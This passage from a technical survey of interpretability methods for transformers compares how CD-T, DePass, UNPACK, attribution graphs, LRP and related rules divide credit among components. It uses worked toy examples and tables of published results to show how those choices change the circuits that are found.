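The algorithms below are easier to compare on a very small network. It has two tokens with values 6 and 2, one attention head, and no normalization or MLP. At the second position, the head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on the second, and it copies values unchanged. The output there is 2 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.6.

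### CD-T: one source at a time

CD-T, the method of Hsu and colleagues, searches for a circuit in rounds:

1. Take the model's output as the first target.
2. For each head before the target, split its activation into the deviation from its mean and the mean itself, and carry both parts forward to the target.
3. Score each head by the size of its relevant part at the target.
4. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, then drop any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.
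5. Make the new heads the targets and repeat, until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

Carrying one split forward takes about as much compute as running the model once, or less if one stores the activations before the source. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes up to 144 runs per prompt. Treating each head at each of 15 positions as a separate source raises this to 2,160. The parts pass through everything between source and target, so the score combines a head's direct effect with its effects through other components.

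When the target is the model's output, the score is usually the task's own measure, applied to the relevant part. For a set T of internal targets, the score of a source s is

R(s, T) = Σₜ ‖βₜ‖₁ / ‖γₜ‖₁,

where the bars denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Hsu and colleagues point out that this score ignores the direction of a contribution, so a head that works against the task can rank as high as one that supports it. They see an advantage in this, because it helps to find the heads in the name circuit that lower the correct name's logit.

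However, the score is higher for a relevant part that points in the same direction as the target than for an equally large one that points the opposite way. Suppose the target is a single number, 6. A relevant part of 3 leaves a remainder of 3 and scores 1, while a part of −3 leaves a remainder of 9 and scores ⅓. A part of 5.9 leaves a remainder of 0.1 and scores 59. The effect is weaker in a long vector, where a part usually has the same sign as the target in some entries and the opposite sign in others.

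Two other choices appear only in the appendix. The first is to divide each score by the average score in the source's layer, because passing through more layers changes the typical size of the parts. A head's rank then depends mainly on how its score compares with the others in its layer. If four heads in one layer all score 10, each gets a rescaled score of 1. If the scores in another layer are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the last head gets 2.5 and ranks above all four heads in the first layer.

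The second choice concerns entries where the relevant part and the remainder have opposite signs. To keep the calculation stable over many layers, Hsu and colleagues set one of the two to zero and the other to their sum. Parts of 5 and −4.9 become either 0.1 and 0 or 0 and 0.1, as the description doesn't specify which part keeps the sum. This preserves completeness but erases suppression. If the head under study contributed the −4.9, the parts passed to later layers no longer show how much it lowered the entry.

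Hsu and colleagues ran the rounds on the name task, choosing the positions by hand. The first round found the name movers, and the second, with the name movers as targets, found three of the S-inhibition heads. The third found several of the heads that detect the repeated name, but missed one (head 9 in layer 6) and included another that is not in the circuit found by hand. Scores from different rounds were on very different scales, and Hsu and colleagues have no normalization to make them comparable.

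On average across three tasks, CD-T ranked attention heads in the circuits found by hand above other heads 97% of the time. It took seconds, while ACDC, an older method based on repeated patching, often took hours.

In the small network, let the relevant part be the first token, with zero as its reference. The second position's query has no relevant part, so both relevant scores are zero and both relevant weights are 0.5. The first token gets 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 and the remainder gets 4.6.

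### DePass: all parts in one pass

DePass, from Hong and colleagues, begins with an ordinary run that records every normalizer, attention pattern and neuron activation. A second pass then carries all the parts together. At each layer it

- multiplies all the parts at a position by the same recorded scaling factor,
- moves each part between positions with the recorded attention weights, and
- divides each neuron's recorded activation among the parts with the softmax rule.

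In the small network, the first token gets 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the second gets 2 + 0.2 = 2.2.

The parts remain vectors throughout the network, so one can read them at any layer and along any direction. For example, Hong and colleagues split the stream of a multilingual model at layer 15 into a part along the directions that identify the language and a part containing everything else. For a German prompt, the language part favoured words such as "nicht" and "keine" after the last layer, while the other part favoured "Dutch", the answer to the prompt's question.

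One pass covers only the parts chosen at its start. To score heads, Hong and colleagues start at a given layer with one part for each of its heads and one for the rest of the stream, so scoring every head in the model takes one pass per layer. Token parts need a lot of memory, because a text of 100 tokens has 100 parts at each of 100 positions. In a comparison in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, DePass took 15 seconds on a set of short factual prompts and 5,452 seconds on a set of longer passages.

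The softmax over parts also makes the scores depend on how the tokenizer splits words. In one example, the two tokens of "Catalonia" scored 6.16 and 1.27, which sum to 7.43. When Hong and colleagues treated the word as one part from the start, it scored 6.38, and most of the other words scored higher than before. Word scores therefore require a separate run and can't be found by adding up token scores.

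When prompts contained a false statement, Llama 2 7B answered 10.2% of factual questions correctly. Masking the tokens that DePass linked most strongly to untruthfulness raised accuracy to 43.1%.

### UNPACK: one output divided backward

UNPACK, by Chen and colleagues, starts from each component's direct contribution to the target token's logit. Before taking the dot product, it subtracts the vocabulary's average output vector from the target token's, so the credit reflects how much a component raises the target's logit relative to other tokens' logits. For a choice between two names, it subtracts the other name's vector instead.

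It then repeats two stages. The first divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, or an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to how much each contributed along a chosen direction. For components that act directly on the logit, that direction is the target token's. For earlier components, it is the direction of the vector that the attention block or MLP wrote. Chen and colleagues also tried dividing credit by attention weights and activations alone. The first token then got the most credit on 32% of prompts from the name task, although heads that attend to it copy almost nothing from it.

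The second stage passes the credit to the earlier components that supplied the inputs. A neuron has one route, through its pre-activation. A position that a head attended to has three, each with a third of the credit:

- The key route goes to the components that wrote to that position, in proportion to their shares of the query–key score.
- The value route goes to the same components, in proportion to their shares of the value vector.
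- The query route goes to the components that wrote to the position the head attended from.

Each step leads to an earlier layer, so all the credit eventually reaches the embeddings. Because UNPACK labels every step, it also produces a list of paths. In the name task, one path runs from the second "John" through the first MLP into an S-inhibition head by the value route. Chen and colleagues drop amounts below 0.001 when they list paths, but not when they add up the credit for each token.

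In the small network, the second token gets 2 directly, and the head gets 5.6, of which 5.4 comes through the first position and 0.2 through the second. The key and value routes carry two thirds of the 5.4 to the first token, and the query route carries the other third to the second token. The first token's total is 3.6 and the second's is 4.0, so UNPACK ranks the second token higher. DePass ranks them the other way round, though its credits also add up to 7.6.

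The ranking also depends on giving each route a third. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* gives half to the value route and a quarter each to the query and key routes. With these weights, UNPACK's totals would be 4.05 and 3.55, and the first token would be ahead again. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* carries a vector backward instead of an amount of credit, starting with the target token's output vector. Each component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives there, so one backward pass scores every component.

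UNPACK separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than AttnLRP in a test that zeroed tokens in order of credit across 300 sentences. The separation, measured in the target's probability, was 0.085 for UNPACK and 0.066 for AttnLRP.

### When parts nearly cancel

UNPACK divides credit by the ratio rule, so a credit of 1 that arrives at a sum of 5 and −4.9 is split into 50 and −49, as in the earlier example. If the 50 then arrives at another sum like this one, it is split into 2,500 and −2,450. Together with the −49, these credits still total 1, but a few paths now have credits of opposite sign that are far larger than all the others.

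Some backward methods avoid this because the credit that arrives at a sum is proportional to the sum. In gradient times input, for example, parts of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1. With a slope of 2, the sum gets a credit of 0.2, and the parts get 10 and −9.8. The near-zero sum cancels when the credit is divided among the parts, so each share stays proportional to its part. UNPACK lacks this protection at a query–key score, because the key route gets a third of the credit even if the score is close to zero.

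Chen and colleagues therefore put a floor under the denominator. For parts r₁, r₂ and so on, they divide by

sign(Σ rᵢ) · max(|Σ rᵢ|, 0.8 · Σ |rᵢ|).

The absolute values of the shares then never sum to more than 1/0.8 = 1.25. For 5 and −4.9, their absolute values sum to 9.9, so the denominator rises from 0.1 to 7.92. For a credit of 1, the table compares this remedy with two others.

| Treatment | Share of the 5 | Share of the −4.9 | Total |
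|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| Adding a constant of 0.1 to the denominator, as in LRP | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 |
| UNPACK's floor | 0.631 | −0.619 | 0.013 |
| Setting the −4.9 to zero, as CD-T may do | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The floor adds stability but discards almost all the credit at this step. It also takes effect much more often than a safeguard for rare cases would. At 0.8, it applies whenever the negative parts amount to more than a ninth of the positive ones, or the reverse. Within one step, it scales all the shares by the same factor, so their order doesn't change, but across the network it shifts weight toward routes where the parts agree in sign. Some floor is necessary because the token ranking was no better than chance without one.

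The floor limits the size of a share, but the share can still change sign suddenly. Suppose 5 and −4.9 are contributions to a query–key score, and the 5 falls to 4.8. The score moves from 0.1 to −0.1, which hardly affects the attention weight. But the denominator changes sign, so the shares become −0.62 and 0.63, and the component that raised the score now gets negative credit. This reversal has no special meaning, because softmax depends only on differences between scores and not on whether a score is above or below zero.

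### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how, on one prompt, a transcoder's active features influence one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it from four kinds of node: active features, token embeddings, error terms for what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and the logits of likely next tokens.

With the attention patterns and normalizers frozen, every route from one feature to the next is linear. A feature writes a vector to the stream, heads copy it between positions with fixed weights, and the next feature takes a weighted sum of what arrives. Adding up all these routes gives a single weight w, and the edge between the two features is

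edge = activation of the first feature × w.

If the first feature has an activation of 3 and the weight w is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, so there is no interaction to divide. The choices are in freezing the attention patterns and normalizers and in the transcoder's features. The patterns and normalizers differ on another prompt, so the weights do too.

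To get the edges into a feature, Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass from it, blocking the gradient at every nonlinear operation. About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning makes the graph readable. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, a path's influence is the product of its edges. If a feature supplies 60% of another feature's input, which supplies 50% of a logit's, its influence by that path is 30%. The sum over paths of every length is

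A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Pruning uses absolute values, which cannot cancel, so it avoids UNPACK's difficulty. For example, inputs of 5 and −4.9 get weights of 0.505 and 0.495. But these weights don't distinguish an input that activates a feature from one that suppresses it, and both look important even if together they have almost no effect. The edges in the finished graph do keep their signs.

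The largest gap that Ameisen and colleagues describe comes from freezing the attention patterns, which in many cases leaves the graph "essentially useless". Asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, the model answers "B", the option for 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. In another example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention.

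Inactive features are missing too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about someone well known. Explaining why the model answers requires knowing what suppressed the "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Error terms can also hide most of a computation. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

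On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

### The methods by rule

The table adds three methods that Arras and colleagues compare in their 2025 transformer study. ALTI-Logit splits a logit into the contributions of each block. It traces the attention contributions back to tokens by multiplying matrices that describe how each layer mixes positions, but it does not split the MLP contributions. The row for LRP describes the version used for transformers before AttnLRP.

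| Method | Direction | Normalizer | Activation | Query × key | Softmax | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | forward | unspecified | unspecified | part-alone | part-alone | part-alone |
| DePass | forward | frozen | softmax | frozen | frozen | value |
| UNPACK | backward | frozen | ratio | equal | unchanged | thirds |
| Attribution graphs | backward | frozen | transcoder | frozen | frozen | value |
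| ALTI-Logit | forward | frozen | none | frozen | frozen | value |
| LRP | backward | frozen | ratio | frozen | frozen | value |
| AttnLRP | backward | frozen | ratio | equal | gradient | equal |
| *Layer-wise Target Propagation* | backward | frozen | ratio | equal | gradient | equal |

In the last column, "value" means that the value gets all the credit, and "thirds" means that the value gets one third and the attention weight gets two thirds. "Unchanged" means that UNPACK passes an attention weight's credit to its score without adjustment.

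For activation functions, Hsu and colleagues refer to earlier work on contextual decomposition. That work covers tanh, sigmoid and ReLU, but GPT-2 uses GELU, so readers have to look in CD-T's code for the rule it applies, as they do for layer normalization.

The last two rows match in every column, and the equations agree too. Splitting the credit equally between weight and value, then splitting the weight's half equally between query and key, gives the value a half and the query and key a quarter each, which are the default weights of *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. The two methods therefore divide a logit in the same way on paper, but they carry out the calculation differently.

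## How the choice of rule changes the circuit

The rules described so far divide the same activations differently, and these differences carry over to any circuit selected from the resulting credits. It is hard to say how much they matter in practice, because there is little direct evidence on circuits. Most of the comparisons below score input tokens or individual components. Only a few extract circuits, and nearly all of those change several rules at once.

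### How a threshold turns credits into a circuit

In the earlier attention head example, source A supplies the value and source B sets the scores. A threshold of 0.2 keeps both sources under the Shapley split (0.741 and 0.241) but only A under freezing (0.982 and 0). A threshold of 0.5 keeps only A under both of these rules and drops both sources under AttnLRP (0.491 and 0.035).

Selecting a fixed number of components removes some of these differences. All three rules rank A above B, so a one-source circuit would always contain A. But if a third source has a credit of 0.1 under every rule, a two-source circuit contains A and B under the Shapley split, and A and the third source under freezing or AttnLRP. The ranking stays the same if a rule doubles every credit, but it can change if the rule favours one kind of source, such as those that supply values.

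Thresholds also differ in how they treat negative credit. In their study of the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues keep a neuron if its credit is at least 0.5% of the sum of the five largest logits. As written, this condition excludes every neuron with negative credit, however large. If a component's credit changes sign with the rule, as one part's did in the gated-MLP example, that alone would move it into or out of such a circuit. Arora and colleagues rank edges by magnitude instead, so a strong negative connection stays in.

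### Circuits found with different methods

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selects the 10% of components with the highest credit. A task's circuit consists of the components selected on at least half of its prompts.

The paper does this with RelP, in the version that freezes the attention patterns, and with EAP-IG. EAP-IG is a version of attribution patching that averages the true gradient over five points between the altered prompt and the normal one. The two methods therefore differ at every nonlinear operation.

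For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of only 0.23, which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 37% of their components. The overlap is above chance, since two circuits that each contained a random tenth of the model's components would overlap by about 0.05. But EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so switching the method changed the circuit more than switching the task did. For circuits of individual neurons, switching the task changed the circuit more. The two methods overlapped by 0.16 on the same task, while circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons.

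| Average or median result | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, components | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| The same, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, components | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Extra loss from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's, components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| The same, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Necessity is how much more accuracy a model loses from removing the circuit than from removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs, divided by the model's original accuracy. The components EAP-IG found were much more necessary than those RelP found. The scores were closer for neurons, at 0.57 for EAP-IG and 0.52 for RelP on Gemma 2 2B, and 0.41 for EAP-IG and 0.50 for RelP on its instruction-tuned version.

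The paper's broad conclusion still holds when the method changes. Circuits of heads and MLPs recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task, while circuits of neurons are specific but recur much less. Claims that a particular head or MLP belongs to the circuit are less secure.

The EAP-IG and RelP circuits also differ in composition. MLPs make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Across models, EAP-IG selects more components from early layers than RelP does. RelP's frozen attention could explain part of this difference in depth. Early components have more attention blocks after them, so they lose more credit when credit can't pass through the attention patterns. The paper does not test this explanation, and any of the other rules could contribute.

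The circuit also depends on the share of prompts required for inclusion. Under EAP-IG, components that appear in the circuits of at least 85% of prompts cover an average of 60.8% of each prompt's circuit, and those that appear for every prompt cover 38.5%. For neurons, coverage is effectively zero at 85%. A small change of rule can have a large effect near the cutoff. With a 50% cutoff, for example, a component that qualifies on 52% of prompts under one rule and 48% under another is included only under the first.

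Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made a smaller comparison, using RelP and integrated gradients to find circuits for verb agreement in Pythia 70M. They selected units on 300 examples, then replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean and measured how much of the model's performance remained on 100 other examples. The two methods did about equally well when the units were sparse autoencoder features. RelP did better with neurons, and also with features when the researchers removed the error terms of the attention and MLP blocks. These results measure only the circuits' performance, and two circuits can perform equally well with different units.

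The label "RelP" also covers two sets of rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient throughout attention, while Arora and colleagues and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* freeze the attention patterns. Results from one version may not hold for the other, especially for heads that act by changing where later heads attend.

The advantage of one method over another also depends on the units. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP improved on integrated gradients for both neurons and entries of the residual stream. It helped only slightly for autoencoder features of MLP outputs, and not at all for those of the residual stream.

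Their experiment on edges comes closest to changing one thing at a time. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections on one example, and ranked the connections in three ways. Two rankings use RelP with the same splitting rules. One measures the total effect, so credit between two neurons may pass through other MLPs. The other blocks the gradient at those MLPs, which leaves only the direct effect.

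The direct version gave the best circuits of the three, retaining more than 80% of the model's performance with about 100,000 edges. Avoiding double counting is a likely reason. If neuron A affects neuron C only through neuron B, the total effect credits an edge from A to C as well as the edges from A to B and from B to C, and the superfluous edge takes up a place in the ranking. This experiment compares real circuits, but it varies the paths that credit may take while keeping the rule for every nonlinear operation the same.

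A circuit's good performance doesn't fully determine which components belong in it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for verb agreement in Pythia 1B with one attention head and 18 neurons. The candidates came from a RelP ranking, plus a few neurons that the researchers added by hand because other methods had identified them. The researchers dropped three of the 21 candidates because removing them made almost no difference. Setting the circuit to its mean activations removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Doing the same to the head and all the MLPs containing the circuit's neurons removed 83%, although those MLPs have about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. The paper presents the circuit as one route among several, and a head outside it also carries information about the subject's number.

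### Scores for edges and components

Other studies compare the scores themselves with the results of actual patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) does this for edges, using the true gradient. The estimated effects were only weakly related to the measured ones (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. On one outlying edge, the output curve flattened as the activation moved toward its value on the other prompt, so the slope at the start overstated the total change. Even so, the method was better at finding circuits than the older approach of repeated patching. Inaccurate scores can still produce a good circuit if the important edges rank near the top.

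Modified rules can bring the scores much closer to the measured effects. In GPT-2, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues change only the rules for layer normalization and GELU. The earlier table shows their results for MLP outputs, and the next one shows the correlations with actual patching for the other two kinds of activation they tested.

| Model | Residual stream, true gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, true gradient | Attention outputs, RelP |
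|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

In GPT-2 small, the true gradient was already accurate for attention outputs, and RelP did slightly worse. RelP's large gain was for MLP outputs, so switching to it could mainly change the MLPs in a circuit that contains both heads and MLPs. But these results are correlations between scores, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not extract circuits from them.

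### Changing one step of UNPACK

Chen and colleagues varied two steps of their backward method UNPACK while keeping the rest fixed. Both tests use GPT-2 small and score tokens.

In the first test, mentioned earlier, heads and MLPs divide credit by attention weights and activations alone instead of by contributions to the written output. Chen and colleagues ran it on three kinds of prompts, 50 of each, and tracked the first token.

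| Prompts | First token ranks highest, weights alone | First token ranks highest, written output | Its share of positive credit, weights alone | Its share of positive credit, written output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 32% | 0% | 28.9% | 18.8% |
| Factual recall | 18% | 0% | 22.3% | 13.0% |
| General text | 4% | 0% | 9.2% | 6.5% |

Using the written output matters most on short prompts, where there are few other tokens to receive credit. It reduces the first token's credit but leaves a substantial amount, so a low enough threshold would include that token under either rule.

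The second test varies the floor under the denominator. For each of 15 short prompts, it checks whether zeroing tokens from most to least important lowers the correct answer's probability faster than zeroing them in the opposite order. Without a floor, this happened on eight prompts, which is about chance. With any floor from 0.2 to 2, it happened on all 15.

This stability reveals little about the size of the credits, because the test depends only on the order of the tokens. At a floor of 2, the denominator is always twice the sum of the absolute contributions, so every division discards at least half of the credit, even when nothing cancels. Credit that takes a long route through the network then shrinks much more than credit that takes a short one, and the test did not detect this difference.

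Chen and colleagues describe their results as stable across the method's remaining choices, but they varied only the floor in their sensitivity test. They kept the weights for queries, keys and values at a third each in every experiment. In the two-token network of the previous section, changing those weights reversed the ranking of the tokens.

### Moving products between the subject and the biases

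Jumelet and colleagues provide a clean test of how interactions are assigned, because they can change the interaction set and keep everything else fixed. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs. It extends the earlier verb results, with the Shapley split averaged over all orders, to sentences in which the word before the verb is a noun of the same number as the subject, or a name.

| Sentences | Full model | Subject | Subject without products that involve biases | Biases only |
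|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, singular noun | 99.2 | 93.0 | 72.7 | 99.8 |
| Plural subject, plural noun | 99.0 | 100 | 99.8 | 7.0 |
| Singular subject, name | 99.3 | 97.7 | 76.2 | 99.4 |
| Plural subject, name | 68.9 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 1.3 |

The second and third columns of results use the same activations and splitting rule, and differ only in that the third leaves products involving biases out of the subject's part. Leaving them out lowers the figure for singular subjects by about 20 percentage points and has almost no effect on the figure for plural ones. A reader would therefore conclude that a singular subject nearly always produces the right verb by itself if those products count toward the subject, but that the right verb often depends on the biases too if they don't.

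Part of the difference comes from the last layer, whose bias favours plural verbs on average. Without that bias, the first row's 93.0 and 72.7 become 99.7 and 88.7, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 11.

In the last row, the full model chooses the right verb 68.9% of the time, but the subject's part alone does so 98.3% of the time, which shows how much the rest of a sentence can counteract the subject's effect on the verb. In all these experiments, the model predicts from part of its activations, and no component is removed from the network. The results are therefore evidence about the role of a word, and only indirectly about a circuit.

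### Freezing attention or passing credit through it

The main difference between LRP and AttnLRP is that only LRP freezes the attention patterns. Arras and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in transformers on about 29,000 natural sentences. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb, and measured how highly it ranked the verb's subject. Their metric, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, and evaluates only the token scores.

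| Model | LRP, attention frozen | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| BERT large | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 |

Freezing attention gives better results than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but worse results on BERT and Llama. Arras and colleagues cannot explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar components. Gated MLPs may be one factor. Llama's MLPs contain products that GPT-2's do not, and AttnLRP has a different rule for products, so on Llama the two methods may differ in more than how they treat attention. But BERT has no gated MLPs either, so gating cannot be the whole explanation.

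Another possible explanation is the token that marks the beginning of the text. On Llama 3.2 1B, LRP placed the subject among the top two tokens in 69.0% of sentences. Given the mean reciprocal rank of 0.533, the subject came first in at most 38% of sentences, compared with about half or more on GPT-2 small. A single other token may often have ranked first. In the paper's Llama examples, ALTI-Logit, which also freezes attention, gives the beginning-of-text token a high score. Repeating the ranking without that token would test this explanation.

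Chen and colleagues compared the same two treatments of attention on the name task in GPT-2 small. In the "Mary and John" prompt, the second "John" leads the model to avoid repeating that name. They measured this token's share of all positive credit for predicting "John" instead of "Mary". It received 26.2% when the method froze attention and 2.1% under AttnLRP. Freezing blocks the path through the name movers' attention, so the method cannot trace the suppression back to the second "John".

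The raw figures exaggerate the difference, though. On control prompts with three different names, a name in the same position got 73.9% of the credit for predicting itself with attention frozen, and 54.5% under AttnLRP. For predicting an unrelated name, it got 2.5% and −4.3%. Chen and colleagues measure suppression as the fraction of the distance between these two levels that the repeated name's credit has fallen:

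(73.9 − 26.2) / (73.9 − 2.5) = 0.67 with attention frozen

(54.5 − 2.1) / (54.5 + 4.3) = 0.89 under AttnLRP.

Freezing attention therefore still reveals about two thirds of the suppression, probably because the frozen patterns come from a run in which the name movers already attended less to "John". The method captures the result of the suppression but does not attribute it to its cause. Chen and colleagues also stress that no ground truth exists for this comparison, so a higher value does not make a method better.

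AttnLRP also did better in their token-zeroing test on 300 sentences. It reached a separation of 0.066, compared with 0.049 for the version with frozen attention, and ranked the tokens in the right direction on 99% of sentences, compared with 91%. Both results come from GPT-2 small, the model on which Arras and colleagues found that freezing worked better. The two tests measure different things, since one rewards giving high credit to the grammatical subject and the other rewards finding any token whose removal lowers the answer's probability.

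The choice of quantity to explain mattered much more than the treatment of attention. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP to GPT-2's raw logit for the target token, which is typically around −100, it ranked the tokens in the right direction on only 6% of sentences. They got the 99% by first subtracting the vocabulary's average logit from the target's. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, but here the offset made the total credit negative on nearly every sentence and reversed the ranking.

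## Checking a decomposition and reporting its choices

When two rules select different circuits from the same activations, researchers need evidence other than the credits to choose between them. They use many tests for this, but some are so easy that nearly every rule passes, and others inherently favor one kind of rule.

### Tests that most rules pass

Completeness is easy to check but little help in choosing a rule, as the product xy showed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by construction. It is still worth running because it catches programming errors, such as a forgotten bias or a product counted twice. Arras and colleagues describe a version for LRP, in which the token credits should sum to the logit when all the model's biases are set to zero.

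Sarpong and Commey also describe two randomization checks. One replaces the model's weights with random values, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. If the credits don't change substantially in both cases, they can't reflect what the model has learned. Gradient times input and integrated gradients pass both checks, although their credits for the cube (5 + 1)³ sum to 648 and 216, respectively. The checks can therefore reveal a broken method, but they don't help in choosing between these two.

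### Deleting sources and predicting the effect

A deletion test removes sources in order of credit and measures how quickly the output falls. It can distinguish any two rules that rank the sources differently. But if the test deletes only one source, the removal rule scores best by definition, because its top source is the one whose deletion lowers the output most.

Deleting several sources in a row can reverse which ranking lowers the output more. Suppose the output is max(a, b) + c, with a = b = 5 and c = 1. The removal rule gives a and b nothing, because removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so it ranks c first. The Shapley split gives 2.5 to a, 2.5 to b and 1 to c. The first deletion lowers the output from 6 to 5 under the removal ranking and leaves it at 6 under the Shapley ranking. After two deletions, the output is 5 under the removal ranking and 1 under the Shapley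 ranking.

The result also depends on what replaces a deleted source. A model may do badly on a blanked-out input because its training data contained no such inputs, and the drop then reveals little about the importance of what was deleted. Sarpong and Commey describe retraining the model on the altered data to fix this, but that takes a full training run for every point on the curve. A second reference value is a useful precaution here too, and it takes less computation than retraining.

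Deletion uses only the order of the credits, whereas a measure called infidelity also uses their sizes. To compute infidelity for removals, we remove various sets of sources, predict each change in output by adding up the credits of the removed sources, and average the squared errors. The table shows the results for xy with x = 2 and y = 3, giving equal weight to removing x alone, y alone, and both together.

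| Rule | Credits | Error, x removed | Error, y removed | Error, both removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-alone, each part in turn | 0, 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Removal | 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Signal-takes-all | 0, 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley or equal split | 3, 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Best possible credits | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best credits for this test sum to 8, so they aren't complete. If the test never removed both factors together, the removal rule would have no error. The choice of which sets to remove therefore largely determines which rule scores best. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that popular measures of this kind correlate only weakly with one another, and that the best method on one is often the worst on another.

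### Hand-found circuits and annotated words

Overlap with a circuit that people found by hand can distinguish between splitting rules. But people found those circuits by patching with a particular alternative prompt, and another prompt might have produced a different circuit. The comparison also favors rules that resemble patching.

Hsu and colleagues call these hand-found circuits an "imperfect reference standard" and add a comparison with random circuits. On each of three tasks, their best circuit matched the full model more closely than at least 80% of random circuits did, even when the random ones contained about 60% of the model. This is a weak test that circuits from several splitting rules could pass. The hand-found circuits also matched the model better than CD-T circuits of equal size.

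Researchers often check token credits against annotated words, such as the subject of each verb. Errors in the annotations can change the score more than the choice of rule does. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb, and reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. With corrected annotations, Arras and colleagues got 0.81. Switching between LRP and AttnLRP on the same model changed the score by only 0.07.

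The choice of measure can also change how the methods rank. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit beats LRP by mean reciprocal rank (0.81 to 0.71), but LRP puts a larger share of its positive credit on the subject (37% to 34%).

### How Chen and colleagues checked UNPACK

Chen and colleagues tested their backward method, UNPACK, against the results of interventions. In the first check, described in the section on query–key scores, they compared a component's influence on later heads with the rise in prediction error after subtracting the component's output from those heads' inputs. They did the same for later MLPs, measuring influence on 1,000 sentences and the rise in error on 200 others.

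The table gives the rank correlation between the two measurements, averaged over layers.

| Model | Components removed | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations are high at every size, from 0.72 to 0.96, but each layer contributes only five components, chosen to cover the range of scores. With five items, swapping two adjacent items in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9. A component that writes a longer vector will tend to have a higher score, and removing it will tend to do more damage, so vector length would be a useful baseline.

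Rank correlations can't test shares either, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same correlation as scores of 1, 10 and 100. The check also doesn't test most of the splitting rules, because Chen and colleagues compute these scores before UNPACK passes any credit backward. The correlations would be the same with a different floor or a different division among queries, keys and values.

The second check does use the backward credits. It extends the earlier ranking of the heads that feed the name movers to three more connections for which the hand-found circuit specifies a route. The table shows the median rank of the expected group and, in brackets, how often that group appeared in the ranking.

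| Connection | Route in the hand-found circuit | Result by that route | Result by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | query | 1 (100%) | key: 10 (48%) |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 1 (95%) | key: 4 (91%) |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 2 (96%) | key: 5 (93%) |
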